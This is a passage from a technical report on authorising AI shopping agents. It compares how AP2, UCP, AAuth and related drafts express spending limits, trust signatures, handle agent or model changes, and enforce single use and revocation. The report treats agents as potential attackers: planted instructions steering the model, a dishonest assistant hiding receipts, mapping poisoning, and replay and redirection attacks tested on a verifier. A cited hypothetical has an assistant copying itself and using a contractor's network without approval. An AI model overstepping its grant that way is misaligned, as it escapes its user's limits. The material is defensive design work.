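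This means the controls must allow only what the user approved. In the mail case, ⟦P⟧ contains only (send, S, Alice). The credential allows any content and any recipient, so the left-hand side also contains (send, S, Bob) and (send, payroll file, Alice). The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. It would hold if the mail service accepted only Alice's address and a message whose hash matched that of S.

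The condition rules out excess permission, but an implementation can meet it and still block useful work. For example, a mail service that refused every message would meet the condition.

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a program can check the condition when three things are true:

1. The policy and the descriptions of what the tools do use a restricted language in which a computer can always reach an answer, such as Datalog or rules over finite lists.
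2. The translation α errs on the side of caution. If an address might be a mailing list, α has to count everyone who could be on it as a recipient.
3. The agent has no way to act that bypasses the controls.

A check on rules about order or running totals has to cover whole sequences of actions. Some policies can't be decided by fixed rules at all. A program can compare a message with the hash of S, but it can't decide this way whether a new summary "leaves out anything sensitive".

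When two vendors are involved, neither may be able to run the check alone. Vendor A has Ana's policy, but only seller C knows exactly what its order system does, and α depends on both.

### How a $158 ticket passes a $150 limit

Suppose seller C accepts Kroehl's authorisation envelopes, and Ana's sets `max_transaction_value` to $150. Kroehl defines this as the maximum value of any single transaction and requires a currency, but doesn't specify whether fees count. Seller C stores the ticket price in a field called `amount` and its booking fee in another. For a $140 ticket with an $18 fee, its software compares only the $140 with her $150 limit, accepts the order and charges Ana $158.

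The signature is valid and the arithmetic is correct, but seller C's α translates a $158 purchase into a $140 one in the condition's terms.

Making verifiers more consistent doesn't fix this. Under the optional finer rules in Kroehl's draft, two verifiers that evaluate the same mandate and transaction must produce byte-identical results. If the transaction record has 140 in the field the rule names, both will approve it. The draft makes the error easier to find later, because each decision must list the field tested, its value and the limit. Ana's bank could see that seller C had tested 140 and charged 158.

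AP2 handles this case better. Its price limit applies to `payment_amount`, which AP2 defines as the final value, and the credential provider, not the seller, checks the limit. A payment of 15800 cents exceeds the limit of 15000, so it fails regardless of what seller C calls its fields. A fee that seller C collected at the door would still not be checked.

Software can easily misread even well-documented purchase data. The checkout that a seller signs under UCP has separate `line_items` and `totals` fields, so software has to read the right one. In one of AP2's examples, a $199 pair of trainers is listed as 199.0 in the checkout and 19900 in the payment mandate. A program that compared the two without converting them would be off by a factor of 100.

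Ana's 18:00 deadline causes less trouble. Kroehl requires times in UTC, and AP2 expresses them as seconds since a fixed moment. Once Ana's software converts the deadline from her local time, both sellers will read it the same way.

### Four ways to write a limit

| Form | Ana's limit in that form | What a service that has never met the issuer can evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope string | `tickets:buy:max_150` | Whether the string matches one it already knows |
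| Structured authorisation details (RFC 9396) | An object of type `ticket_purchase` with a maximum price | The fields, if it defined or adopted that type |
| AP2 typed constraint | `payment.amount_range` with a maximum of 15000 and the currency USD | Any limit type it has implemented, using a published rule |
| AAuth mission | "One ticket, $150 at most including all fees" | Nothing by fixed rules, so it relies on Ana's person server |

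**Scope strings.** Kroehl describes OAuth scopes as strings that each issuer defines, with no meaning that a machine can evaluate for an agent's task. Kumar's March draft (section 4) tried to add such a meaning with strings like `payments:initiate:max_500`. A person can guess what that string means, but seller C's software needs a rule for parsing it. The string also doesn't specify a currency.

**Structured authorisation details.** RFC 9396, an OAuth extension from 2023, replaces the string with a JSON object. Ana's could look like this:

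```json
{
  "type": "ticket_purchase",
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "locations": ["https://seller-c.example"],
  "max_price": { "amount": "150.00", "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The `type` determines which other fields can appear and what they mean. Each service can define its own types, and an authorisation server must refuse any type it doesn't know. The extension offers a few common field names, including `actions` and `locations`, but none for a price limit. Seller B could therefore define `max_price` to include fees, while seller C excludes them. Madhira concludes that structured details do more to make a request specific than to make it portable, since two services can both follow the standard and still apply different business rules to the same object.

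AP2 expresses limits as typed constraints. Anyone who adds a type must give it a unique name, a schema that states which fields the agent can hide, and an evaluation algorithm. A verifier that has never dealt with vendor A can therefore look up how to evaluate a constraint and apply that rule. Version 0.2 defines ten types, eight for payments and two for checkouts.

Vendors could still interpret some of these rules differently. A monthly payment passes if it is "sufficiently separated in time" from the last one, but AP2 doesn't specify whether that means 30 days or a calendar month. A payee must be on the permitted list, but the rule doesn't specify whether the identifier, the name, the website or all three must match. In the example of a total budget, the maximum is 1000.00, but the payments counted against it are in cents. A developer who added them without converting would stop the agent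 at $10 instead of $1,000.

**Missions.** A mission is written in plain language, so Ana can state wishes that no limit type covers, such as "including all fees". But seller C can't test a sentence the way it tests a number, and if each seller used its own language model to interpret the sentence, the results could differ. AAuth has Ana's person server interpret the mission for every seller, which makes the interpretation more consistent. The person server still relies on the seller's description of the order, though. If seller C described the order as costing $140, the person server could approve it and Ana would still pay $158.

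### Limits the seller doesn't recognise

Suppose Ana also wants the ticket to be refundable, and vendor A writes this as a type of limit that seller C doesn't recognize. If seller C rejects the grant, Ana may miss a suitable ticket. If seller C ignores the limit, she may get a ticket she can't return. Rejecting a grant never allows an effect outside ⟦P⟧, but ignoring a limit can.

AP2 rejects the order, as section 3 explained, but the assistant can then ask Ana to approve it directly. AP2's *Agent Authorization* also allows a fallback to an ordinary checkout, both in this case and when a seller doesn't accept mandates at all. These fallbacks may let the purchase go through, but Ana has to be available, so she loses the main benefit of an open mandate.

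Madhira proposes the same strict rule for unknown limits. In both designs, the seller also refuses the order if it recognises a limit but lacks the information to check the order against it.

With ordinary signed tokens, by contrast, software that follows the JSON Web Token standard ignores fields it doesn't understand unless the application sets a stricter rule. If vendor A put "refundable only" in a custom field of such a token, seller C might accept the token and ignore the field. The grant would work at more sellers, but without the protection Ana thinks she has.

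Strict rejection also makes it hard to introduce new limits. Until many sellers support a "refundable" type, using it will cause most purchases to fail, so vendors have little reason to include it, and sellers have little reason to support a type that no vendor uses. A vendor may then put the limit in a free-text description instead, which sellers don't have to enforce.

Kroehl's optional limits, mentioned in section 4, are a compromise between rejecting a grant and ignoring its limits. In the draft's example, the maximum price and the list of permitted websites are mandatory, and a rate limit of ten actions an hour is optional. Ana could make the price limit mandatory and the refund optional. But if her assistant drafts the envelope, it might mark the refund as optional even if it matters a great deal to her. The consent screen would have to show her which limits a seller may skip.

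Another option is to allow only a few types of limit, so that every verifier can support all of them. Kroehl's finer rules have three: an exact match, a choice from a list and a range of whole numbers. Madhira's core has four, covering numbers, time windows, lists and text patterns. It leaves out regular expressions, a common way of describing text patterns, because they come in incompatible dialects and some can overload a verifier.

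Either design could express Ana's refund limit as a required value in a field called `refundable`. Seller C would recognise the type of limit, but its order record might call the field `cancellation_policy`. The check would then fail because the record had no `refundable` field. A small set of limit types makes the comparison predictable, but companies still have to agree on which fields to compare.

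### When formats and tools change

AP2 requires an exact match on a mandate's type and version, which can stop a valid grant from working. If seller C switched on Wednesday to software that accepted only version 2, it would reject a mandate that Ana had signed on Monday in an earlier version. Sellers can avoid this by accepting both versions for a time. Madhira proposes a declared overlap period, after which verifiers must reject the old version. A minor update could add alternative field names, but any change that breaks compatibility would need a new major version.

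AP2 has already changed its terminology once. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, explains that press coverage of version 0.1 described intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 has only checkout and payment mandates, and FARIGATE's verifier rejects unknown types. In August 2026, an integration example in *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, still used the name "CartMandate". A developer who copied it could produce a request that a strict version 0.2 verifier would refuse. Refusing the request is inconvenient, but safer than guessing which new type the old name corresponds to.

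Individual limits are less well protected. The name `payment.amount_range` has no version number of its own. If a later edition changed the rule for evaluating the range but kept the names of the limit and the mandate, two verifiers could accept the same document and apply different rules. AP2's maintainers can prevent this by raising the mandate's version number whenever they change the rule for a limit.

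A tool can change what it does while keeping the same name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The user's earlier consent may not cover this, so somebody has to reassess the grant. At seller C, the order function might start enrolling every buyer in a paid membership. Vendor A's software could detect this if the membership appeared in the signed checkout, but if seller C left it out, the documents would look the same as before.

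The survey also covers ETDI, a proposal in which tool providers sign versioned definitions that declare the permissions each tool needs. A client could compare versions and ask Ana to approve again when the definition changes. The client wouldn't detect a change that seller C made on its own servers without updating the definition.

### Shared vocabularies

If companies in the same sector agreed on terms in advance, seller C wouldn't have to guess what vendor A meant. Kroehl starts with six general actions (read, write, delete, pay, invoke and delegate) and proposes that each sector publish its own additions at a stable web address. The draft's travel example needs such an addition, because it permits an agent to "book", which isn't among the six. Kroehl doesn't create a central registry, so two groups of ticket sellers could publish competing definitions of "book".

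Madhira sets out a more detailed scheme, with 27 core field names and further vocabularies for each sector. A service can keep its own field names if it has an approved mapping from the shared names to its own. When a grant arrives, its software does the following:

1. It finds the grant's field name in the core or sector vocabulary.
2. It uses the mapping to find the matching local field.
3. It checks that both fields have the same type, such as a decimal number.
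4. It reads the value and tests the limit.

If the mapping is missing, out of date or contradictory, the service refuses the request and gives the reason.

This would help with `refundable` and `cancellation_policy` if the sector agreed on a common set of values, but the fee problem could remain. Madhira describes `core.amount` as the "monetary or quantitative value for the current action", which leaves unclear whether fees count. Seller C could map it to the $140 ticket price or the $158 total. Both are decimal numbers, so the type check would pass either way. Madhira calls a mapping to the wrong field "semantic alias poisoning" when an attacker exploits it, and accepts that such a mapping could get through if the approval process fails.

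A vocabulary for ticket sales could define a price field that includes all compulsory fees. It could also come with test orders. For example, if the limit is $150, every seller's software must reject a $140 ticket with an $18 fee. The definition is fairly easy to write, but somebody also has to maintain it and check that sellers apply it.

Madhira also proposes that each service publish a signed list of the vocabularies, versions and fields it supports. Ana's assistant could see from the list that seller C doesn't support refund limits, and try seller B without sending Ana's grant to seller C. The list is only a guide, and the service makes its decision when the request arrives. Madhira works through an insurance settlement example by hand but reports no tests with independent companies, so we don't know how often such mappings would work in practice.

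### Effect contracts and intermediaries

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an effect contract lists the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make to outside systems. Seller C's contract could state that an order charges the ticket price plus a booking fee and sends the buyer's name to the venue. Software could compare this with Ana's policy before the assistant placed an order, so vendor A would have some of the information α needs.

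The contract has to be accurate. If it lists effects the tool can't have, the software may block orders that Ana would accept. If it omits an effect, the software may miss a violation. The survey suggests tracking tools' effects by combining program analysis, records of what tools have done and comparisons between versions. Vendor A can't normally analyse code on seller C's servers, so it would have to rely mostly on records and on seller C's honesty. Effect contracts are a proposed direction for research, and the survey doesn't test them.

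An intermediary could do the translation instead. In SUDP, another system that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian that holds the user's credentials then checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. Ana's custodian could be set up to read seller C's booking fee from its separate field, add the $18 to the $140 price, and refuse the order, so seller C wouldn't have to change anything.

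A shared intermediary would also reduce the number of translations. If 20 agent vendors and 50 sellers each used their own terms, direct translation could require 1,000 mappings, one for each pair. With one common vocabulary, 70 would be enough. However, the intermediary has to keep every mapping up to date, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. The original mail problem arose in this kind of translation, so a mistake by the intermediary could remove Ana's limits at many sellers at once. Seller C would also be acting on the intermediary's request, without evaluating Ana's grant itself.

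AP2 already relies on companies between the buyer and the seller to check prices. The credential provider and any card network involved can apply the $150 limit to the final payment without understanding seller C's order records. Ana's other wishes have no equivalent check. A card network can see that she paid $138, but not whether the ticket is refundable or the seat is in the stalls.

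## Whose signature should a service trust, and what happens when the user changes agent?

Before seller C can apply any of Ana's limits, it has to decide whether to accept the signature on them. A valid signature doesn't show whose key made it (section 1), so seller C has to find out whose key it is and what entitles that person or company to give the permission.

In Nelson's protocol, each delegation receipt contains the public key used to check its signature. None of the 15 checks in the draft's verification algorithm confirms that the key belongs to Ana, so a thief could sign a receipt in her name with a new key and it would pass the signature check.

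Even a signature from Ana's own key may not be enough for seller C to trust a grant. If she signs a grant to buy the ticket with her employer's money, seller C has no reason to think she is allowed to spend it. If vendor A signs for her, seller C may know which company signed but still have only its word that Ana agreed.

### Four trust roots

A trust root is a key or registry that a verifier accepts in advance and uses to decide which other keys to trust. The formats described so far rely on four kinds.

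| Trust root | Who could forge Ana's grant | Who can exclude a newcomer | How to recover from a lost key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key on Ana's phone or in her wallet | Anyone who gains control of the key, or the bank that vouches for it | Sellers can refuse a bank, but new agent vendors don't need their approval | The bank vouches for a new key, or Ana registers one at each seller |
| A list of approved agent providers | The provider, or anyone who steals its key | Whoever keeps the list | The provider publishes a new key |
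| Keys published by an authorisation server | The server's operator, or anyone who steals its key | The operator, or a seller that refuses the server | The operator publishes a new key and reissues tokens |
| Decentralised identifiers | Anyone who steals the key, and sometimes the operator of a directory | Anyone can create an identifier, but sellers can ignore it | Ana updates her entry, or starts again with a new identifier |

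AP2 calls the credential that Ana's bank issues for the key in her wallet a "user credential". She can use one credential to authorise many agents. Sellers have to trust the bank but don't need a relationship with each agent. The bank could still cheat by issuing a credential in Ana's name for a key the bank controls. AP2 leaves issuing credentials to other standards, so replacing a lost key is the bank's job, much like replacing a lost card.

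A seller could also trust Ana's key directly, such as a passkey, which AP2 mentions as another possible model. No bank could then forge her grant, but the seller would have to know her key beforehand. Subramanian and Sengupta assume that services such as banks already do, which is reasonable for a bank where Ana has an account but not for a ticket shop she has never used. The IETF's *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)*, a June 2026 draft, also starts from the human principal and claims to need no central registry or trusted third party. Seller B could use such a key to recognise a returning customer, but would need other evidence to connect it to a named person or a card.

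If seller B relies on a list of approved providers, it trusts vendor A itself. Under UCP, seller B finds vendor A's public key in vendor A's published profile and takes vendor A's signature to mean that Ana consented. Vendor A could therefore forge a mandate for any of its customers. According to Descope, an identity software company, AP2's early trust model relied on hand-picked lists of participants, and broader methods such as proof of domain ownership were to follow. Those methods would show seller B which company it was dealing with, but not whether that company asks its customers before it signs.

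An authorisation server can forge grants in much the same way, because it signs for everyone who uses it. Under Kumar's March draft, a server that replaces its key pair has to keep the old public key online until every token signed with the old pair has expired. This makes routine changes smooth, but if the old private key had been stolen, it would let the thief go on signing tokens that services accept. The operator would then have to remove the old public key at once and reissue the genuine tokens.

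A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that software can look up to find its owner's public keys. How decentralised it is depends on the lookup. In Kumar's March draft, agents had DIDs, but services looked them up at the same server that signed the tokens, so one operator controlled both the lookup and the signing. Subramanian and Sengupta discuss a public directory and ordinary domain names as alternatives and acknowledge that users then have to trust the directory or the domain registrars.

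Their proposal also uses `did:jwk`, a type of DID made from the public key itself, so no directory can substitute another key for Ana's. But if she loses the private key, she also loses the identifier and has to set up a new one with every service where she used it.

### Who would run a shared registry?

Suppose five agent vendors want to deal with 1,000 services. These are invented numbers, but they show how the two arrangements grow:

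- **Separate approval by each service:** 5 vendors × 1,000 services = 5,000 bilateral arrangements.
- **A shared registry:** 5 vendors + 1,000 services = 1,005 registrations.

A sixth vendor would need another 1,000 arrangements without the registry, but only one registration with it. Separate approval therefore favours companies that are already large. A small ticket seller might approve only the two or three best-known assistants. AP2's documentation warns of a similar outcome for payments, in which a user's preferred agent works with only some sellers.

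The registry's operator would decide which vendors to admit, what to charge them and when to remove one. An error in the registry could also do more damage. If an attacker got a false key listed for vendor A, all 1,000 services could accept grants forged in vendor A's name. AP2 refers to a "trust list of Agent Providers" but doesn't specify who should keep it.

Card networks could do it, since they already have rules for banks and sellers. But they have a commercial interest in how people pay, and Ana's assistant also does things that involve no payment. The FIDO Alliance has a wider remit, but two of the chairs of its agent authentication group come from Google and OpenAI, which both make agents, so a newcomer might reasonably want someone else to hear its appeal.

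The web's certificate system shows that a shared root can be open to almost anyone. Browsers come with a list of trusted certificate issuers, one of which, Let's Encrypt, issues certificates for free. Subramanian and Sengupta see this as nearly decentralised. But a web certificate only has to establish who controls a domain. To rely on vendor D's statements about its customers, a seller needs to know that vendor D gets real consent and protects its signing key. Someone has to check both, and a small company may struggle to pay for that.

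User credentials seem more promising for new agent vendors, because the seller doesn't have to trust the vendor to report the user's consent honestly. Sellers already accept cards from banks they have never dealt with, through a handful of networks. But banks, card networks and wallet makers could then shut out users or vendors. If Ana's bank doesn't offer a suitable credential, or her wallet's maker blocks vendor D, she may be no better off.

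### When Ana changes assistant

On Wednesday, Ana switches from vendor A's assistant to vendor D's. Her open mandates name the old assistant's key, so the new assistant can't use them. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, this restriction is meant to stop an attacker from using a stolen open mandate for another purchase.

The simplest solution is for Ana to sign again. Vendor D's assistant drafts new mandates containing its own key, and she approves them. If she signs with a bank credential, she can keep using it. If vendor D signs for her, it also has to be on seller B's list, so switching to a small vendor might not work.

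Signing again takes a minute for one ticket, but it would be tedious for someone with forty standing permissions, who may not remember them all. In AP2, the agent stores the signed mandates, so Ana might need vendor A to give her a copy. The old mandates would also still be valid, so both assistants could buy her a ticket unless vendor A stopped its assistant from signing.

Ana could instead keep her permissions somewhere that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as her person server in Hardt's AAuth. The IETF's *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026), an exploratory companion draft that expires on 30 October, describes how to link an agent to a person at that server. Vendor D's assistant could go through this procedure, and the person server could then use its record of what Ana had approved when it issued new tokens.

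She would then depend on the person server. Hardt specifies that a service must treat the same user identifier from a different person server as a different user. If Ana changed servers, seller B would treat her as a new user unless it had another way to match her to her account. She might avoid this by running the server under a domain name she owns, so that its address stayed the same when she changed hosting companies, but few people are likely to do that to buy concert tickets.

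A wallet could do a similar job using the delegation chains described in section 5. Ana would sign one grant to her wallet, and the wallet would sign a narrower grant to whichever assistant she was using. When she switched assistants, the wallet would sign a new grant, and Ana wouldn't have to restate her limits. Sellers would need to accept such chains, though, and AP2 version 0.2 doesn't cover them.

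Vendor A could also transfer the permission by signing a grant to vendor D's assistant. That requires help from a company that is losing a customer, and it wouldn't work if vendor A had closed down. Giving vendor D the private key would be worse, because vendor A could keep a copy and seller B couldn't tell which assistant had placed an order.

Signing again is the only one of these options that AP2 already supports. It fits the protocol's advice to keep mandates short, since there is little reason to transfer a permission that expires in a few days. A wallet or a person server makes more sense for permissions that last months, such as one to pay a monthly bill.

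### When the model changes

Ana can also stay with vendor A and find that her assistant has changed. Nelson's optional model commitment, the measurement mentioned in section 4, is meant to detect this. It is a hash computed from five things:

1. The model's identifier.
2. Its version.
3. A hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that vendor A gives the model.
4. A hash of the settings under which the model runs.
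5. A hash of the receipt, so that vendor A can't reuse the commitment for another grant.

Vendor A signs the commitment, and a protected area of the processor confirms it. The software repeats the calculation just before the assistant acts. If the identifier, system prompt or settings have changed, the protocol classifies the change as malicious substitution and blocks the action. If only the version has changed, the protocol classifies it as a routine update by the model's provider. Vendor A can choose in advance to block updates too, but by default an update only suspends Ana's permission until she approves the new version.

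Even correcting a typing error in the system prompt counts as malicious. But the hash covers the model's name and version, not its internal parameters, so a provider could alter the model without changing the hash by keeping both labels the same. The definitions also look circular, because the commitment includes a hash of the receipt and the signed receipt includes the commitment. Developers would have to agree to leave the commitment out of the receipt when they compute that hash.

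Nelson says that a matching commitment doesn't show that the model is safe or correctly configured. Ana would probably also struggle to judge a new version, because she'd see a different number and have to decide whether she still wanted her ticket.

AP2 ties a mandate to the assistant's key, not its model, so Vendor A could replace the model, keep the key, and go on using Ana's grant. This seems acceptable for one ticket under $150, because the limits apply whichever model is running. Asking Ana to approve again makes more sense when the grant leaves a lot to the model's judgement, such as permission to answer all of her email.

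### Copies that share a key

"Ana's assistant" may not be a single program. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

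Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of connecting an AI's action to a human who can answer for it from the problem of telling AI agents apart as actors with their own goals. A signed grant can help with the first problem if the verifier knows whose key signed it. To address both, they propose a new kind of legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. The entity could act only through its own digital certificate, however many copies of an AI were doing its work.

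If every copy of vendor A's assistant used the same key, any copy that obtained Ana's mandate could use it, even one working for another customer. A thief who extracted the key from one copy could impersonate them all. Seller B's records would show that a copy of vendor A's assistant had placed the order, but not which copy.

According to Hardt, AAuth gives each running copy of an agent its own identifier and key, so a seller can tell the copies apart. If Ana's assistant splits into three copies to watch the two sellers' websites, only the copy whose key is in her mandate can complete a purchase, and the others have to report to it. Alternatively, all three could send their orders to one signing component that holds a key used only for Ana's task and handles one purchase at a time. The copies could then use the key but not extract it.

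*AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* describes a small set of agents in daily use, including one that writes code overnight and one with its own digital wallet. They authenticate with a mix of SSH keys (normally used to log in to remote computers), one shared bearer token and names that the agents assert without proof. The operators conclude that AAuth's agent identities would replace their weakest layer. This is one small deployment, but it fits the survey in section 2, which found shared keys in wide use.

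### Keys that let services track a customer

A separate, lasting key for each agent or user makes mistakes easier to trace, but it also makes Ana easier to follow from one service to another. Agent Auth, another protocol for agent identity, gives each client environment one key pair for all the services it connects to. According to its documentation, a bank and a shop could compare records and discover that they were dealing with the same environment. The designers accept this because a service can build up trust in a key with a history of good behavior, and developers have only one key to manage.

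The alternative is a separate key pair for each service. Sellers B and C would then see unrelated keys, but neither would know about Ana's good record at the other. A seller might reasonably be suspicious of an unknown key, since a fraudster can make new ones as easily as Ana can.

Selective disclosure, which hides chosen parts of a grant, doesn't solve this. In one of AP2's examples, the wallet reveals only the payment credential's identifier, the card network and the card's last four digits. The identifier and the credential's public key stay the same at every seller, and the credential is valid for more than six years. Two sellers that received it could match Ana's purchases without knowing anything else about her.

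Subramanian and Sengupta recommend BBS, a signature method that lets a wallet produce a fresh proof from the same credential each time, so that services can't match the proofs. UCP's mandate extension lists only ECDSA algorithms, an older family without this property, so sellers that follow it would have to add support for BBS. BBS would do little for Ana's privacy when she buys the ticket if seller B needs her name and card to complete the sale. It would help her more when her assistant is only checking prices, because the sellers don't need to know who is asking.

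## Can spending limits and revocation hold across several services?

Suppose Ana's assistant finds a $145 ticket at seller B and another at seller C, and orders both at the same moment. Each seller checks her grant. The signature is valid, the deadline hasn't passed, the order is for one ticket, and $145 is under her $150 limit. Both sellers accept, and Ana pays $290 for two tickets when she wanted one.

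Neither seller made a mistake. One purchase uses up the authority Ana gave the assistant, but the text of the grant stays as it was when she signed it.

### Why two sellers can't enforce one limit separately

Suppose the sellers can't contact each other, or anyone who knows what the other is doing. The limit then fails for the following reasons:

1. Seller B has only the grant and the order in front of it.
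2. It has the same information whether or not seller C has also received an order.
3. It must therefore make the same decision in both cases. If it would sell Ana a ticket while seller C is idle, it will also sell her one while seller C is making a sale.
4. Seller C is in the same position, so when the assistant approaches both, both sell.

Better cryptography wouldn't help, because no document seller B holds contains the information it needs. The assistant could carry a receipt from seller B to seller C, but a dishonest assistant would leave it out, and seller C couldn't tell it was missing.

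Ana could prevent overspending by dividing her $150 limit between the sellers in advance. But if each gets $75, neither can sell her a $145 ticket. She could assign the whole limit to seller B, but then she couldn't buy from seller C.

Dividing the limit works better for many small purchases. In the example from section 1, an agent could place orders of up to $2,000 each and $50,000 a week in total. The company could allow each of ten suppliers $5,000 a week, and any single order would fit within a supplier's share. But a supplier that had used up its share would have to refuse the next order, even if the other nine had sold nothing.

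### Checking and reserving in one step

The alternative is a coordinator, a service that keeps the running total and that both sellers must ask before they sell:

1. Seller B asks the coordinator for $145 under Ana's grant.
2. The coordinator checks that $145 is available and reserves it, in one indivisible step. This leaves $5.
3. Seller C asks for $145 a moment later, and the coordinator refuses.
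4. If seller B completes the sale, the coordinator makes the deduction permanent. If the sale falls through, it releases the money, and the assistant can try seller C.

Step 2 has to be indivisible because the sellers may ask at almost the same time. If the coordinator read the balance and deducted the money in separate steps, it could read $150 for both sellers and approve both requests before deducting anything. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, warns that two concurrent requests can defeat a limit in this way.

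ChainIT's design, the Authority Protocol, reserves the money before it issues permission to pay. The paper, dated 1 September 2026, sets out this sequence for a routine payment:

1. The protocol turns the proposed payment into a standard form and hashes it.
2. It checks the payer's authority, the company's policy and whether anyone has withdrawn the authority.
3. It reserves the amount and obtains any human approval that the policy requires.
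4. It checks everything again and issues a short-lived credential for that exact payment, which works once.
5. An adapter at the payment system recomputes the hash, checks the credential and the reservation, and marks the credential as used before or while it submits the payment.

The paper describes an architecture and an illustrative scenario but reports no measurements. ChainIT acknowledges that existing bank and card systems don't universally accept its credential, so each needs an adapter or some other connection. The reservation protects Ana only if every payment passes through it. An assistant with her card number could pay through an ordinary checkout without the coordinator ever receiving a request.

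A coordinator also has to be available whenever someone wants to buy, and it learns about every purchase. Sellers therefore lose one of the main advantages of a signed grant, the ability to check it without contacting anyone else.

### Who prevents double use in AP2?

AP2's core specification forbids an assistant to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. Under this rule, Ana's assistant would try seller B and go to seller C only after seller B refused. But the rule binds the assistant, which the same specification treats as a potential attacker. The duties it lists for sellers and payment companies cover signatures, hashes and limits, but don't include a general check on whether the assistant has already used the open mandate.

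The full AP2 documentation adds some protection under the heading "Double Spend". Developers must keep the language model from tampering with rejection receipts. The credential provider, card network and payment processor are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens already issued. The seller isn't mentioned. The documentation also makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent responsible for avoiding overlapping mandates. Read literally, this means the language model, which planted instructions can control. This may be a drafting error, because elsewhere the documentation suggests giving this job to the deterministic code described in section 3.

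If that code keeps a record of which mandates it has used, it can act as the coordinator. The sellers don't need to communicate with each other, but they have to trust vendor A to run the code properly, and all copies of the assistant have to share that record.

Ana can get stronger protection by setting a budget. The price range in her section 3 mandate applies to each payment separately, while AP2's budget limit applies to the total. Payment companies must evaluate every limit they receive, so with a $150 budget, her credential provider would have to add up the two payments, which total $290, and refuse the later one.

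AP2's budget is meant to be used with a recurrence limit, which can also cap the number of payments, but the rule for the cap is ambiguous. A payment passes if the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences". A maximum of one therefore allows one ticket if that count includes the payment under review, but two if it includes only earlier payments.

Both limits also depend on a single running total. If the assistant could present Ana's mandate to two credential providers, each could keep its own count and approve $145. Ana can prevent this with another AP2 limit that restricts the mandate to one card or account.

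*ActWithin* (2026), a paper on batches of business payments by agents, points out that AP2 counts approvals and presentations, whereas the paper's own method counts payments that settle. Suppose Ana's credential provider approves $145 and the payment then fails. AP2 requires the provider to add approved amounts to the total, but the budget rule has no provision for subtracting them. Ana could have no ticket and only $5 left in her budget. *ActWithin* describes AP2 version 0.2 as documented on 20 November 2026 and doesn't test its method with AP2.

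### What a test of single-use enforcement found

Where checks are optional, a separate system could enforce them. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that every request must pass through before it reaches a seller or payment company. The eBay researchers published the paper in February, before AP2 version 0.2 was released.

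Their verifier first checks the mandate's signature and age. It then hashes request details such as the task, agent, merchant and scope, and compares the result with a hash in the mandate. Finally, it tries to record the mandate's nonce, a value meant for one use, in a shared registry. Checking for the nonce and recording it is one indivisible operation, so if two copies of a request arrive together, only one can succeed.

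Lan and colleagues tested the verifier with simulated agents and a mock merchant. They tried three attacks: submitting a mandate again in the same context, using it in a different one, and redirecting it. A baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of them. The full verifier stopped all three and produced no false rejections in a test with 5,000 requests. When each added check was tested on its own, the nonce check stopped only repeated use in the same context, and the context check stopped only the other two attacks.

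At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.7 milliseconds. Checking the signature accounted for 2.5 of these and the registry for 1.0.

The perfect scores show that the program follows its rules, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle real attacks. The baseline had neither of the checks needed to stop these attacks, so it was bound to fail. It is also weaker than AP2 version 0.2, in which a closed payment mandate specifies the payee and contains a hash of the checkout. The baseline's 0% therefore doesn't measure how the current protocol would perform.

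Lan and colleagues kept nonces for up to 300 seconds and found that the nonce registry stopped growing at about 12 MB. But each test lasted only ten seconds, which at 10,000 requests a second allows at most 100,000 nonces. At the same request rate and storage per nonce, a full 60-second window would contain 600,000 nonces and take up about 72 MB. That is still manageable, but more than the "several megabytes" they describe.

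Their verifier also wouldn't necessarily stop Ana's assistant from buying two tickets. The assistant can sign one closed mandate for seller B and another for seller C, and both would pass because each would have a new nonce and the right context. To prevent this, the registry would have to record the use of Ana's open mandate, keep that record until Friday, and serve both sellers.

### When nobody knows whether an order went through

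If the assistant orders from seller B and the connection drops before the answer arrives, seller B may have sold the ticket or may never have received the order. Ana could get two tickets if the assistant tries again, or none if it gives up.

A plain single-use check handles retries badly. Lan and colleagues' verifier records the nonce before it forwards the request, so it would reject a legitimate retry as a replay, even if the original request never reached the seller.

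The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the assistant attaches to an order and reuses if it resends the order. The seller can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result instead of selling another ticket. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to online services, accepts retries with the same key and rejects conflicting duplicates. It also marks each payment token as consumed, so the token fails if used again, even if it hasn't expired. *APEX* claims only partial protection against double settlement, and only on a single node. A service that runs on several machines would need them to share a record of used keys and tokens.

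ChainIT treats a timeout after a possible submission as an unknown state. *Provable Authority* requires the adapter to use the idempotency key and the payment system's own reference to find out what happened before it submits anything again.

An idempotency key doesn't help when the assistant switches sellers, because seller C has no record of seller B's orders. Until seller B answers, the coordinator has to keep the $145 reserved. Ana may miss the concert if it waits indefinitely, but she may end up with two tickets if it releases the money after ten minutes. AP2's rejection-receipt rule requires waiting, since the assistant can't try again without a receipt. AP2 leaves the interfaces between companies to UCP or another commerce protocol, so it doesn't itself provide a way to request a missing receipt.

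### How long a withdrawn grant keeps working

Revocation poses the same problem as a shared limit, because a seller that checks Ana's grant offline can't tell that she has withdrawn it.

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute, and its owner withdraws its authority just after it has received a new token:

- **One-hour token:** 20 calls × 60 minutes = 1,200 calls after withdrawal.
- **Five-minute token:** 20 calls × 5 minutes = 100 calls after withdrawal.

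These are worst cases. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the averages are half as large. The five-minute token has to be renewed 12 times an hour instead of once, so a million such agents would need about 3,300 renewals a second instead of 280.

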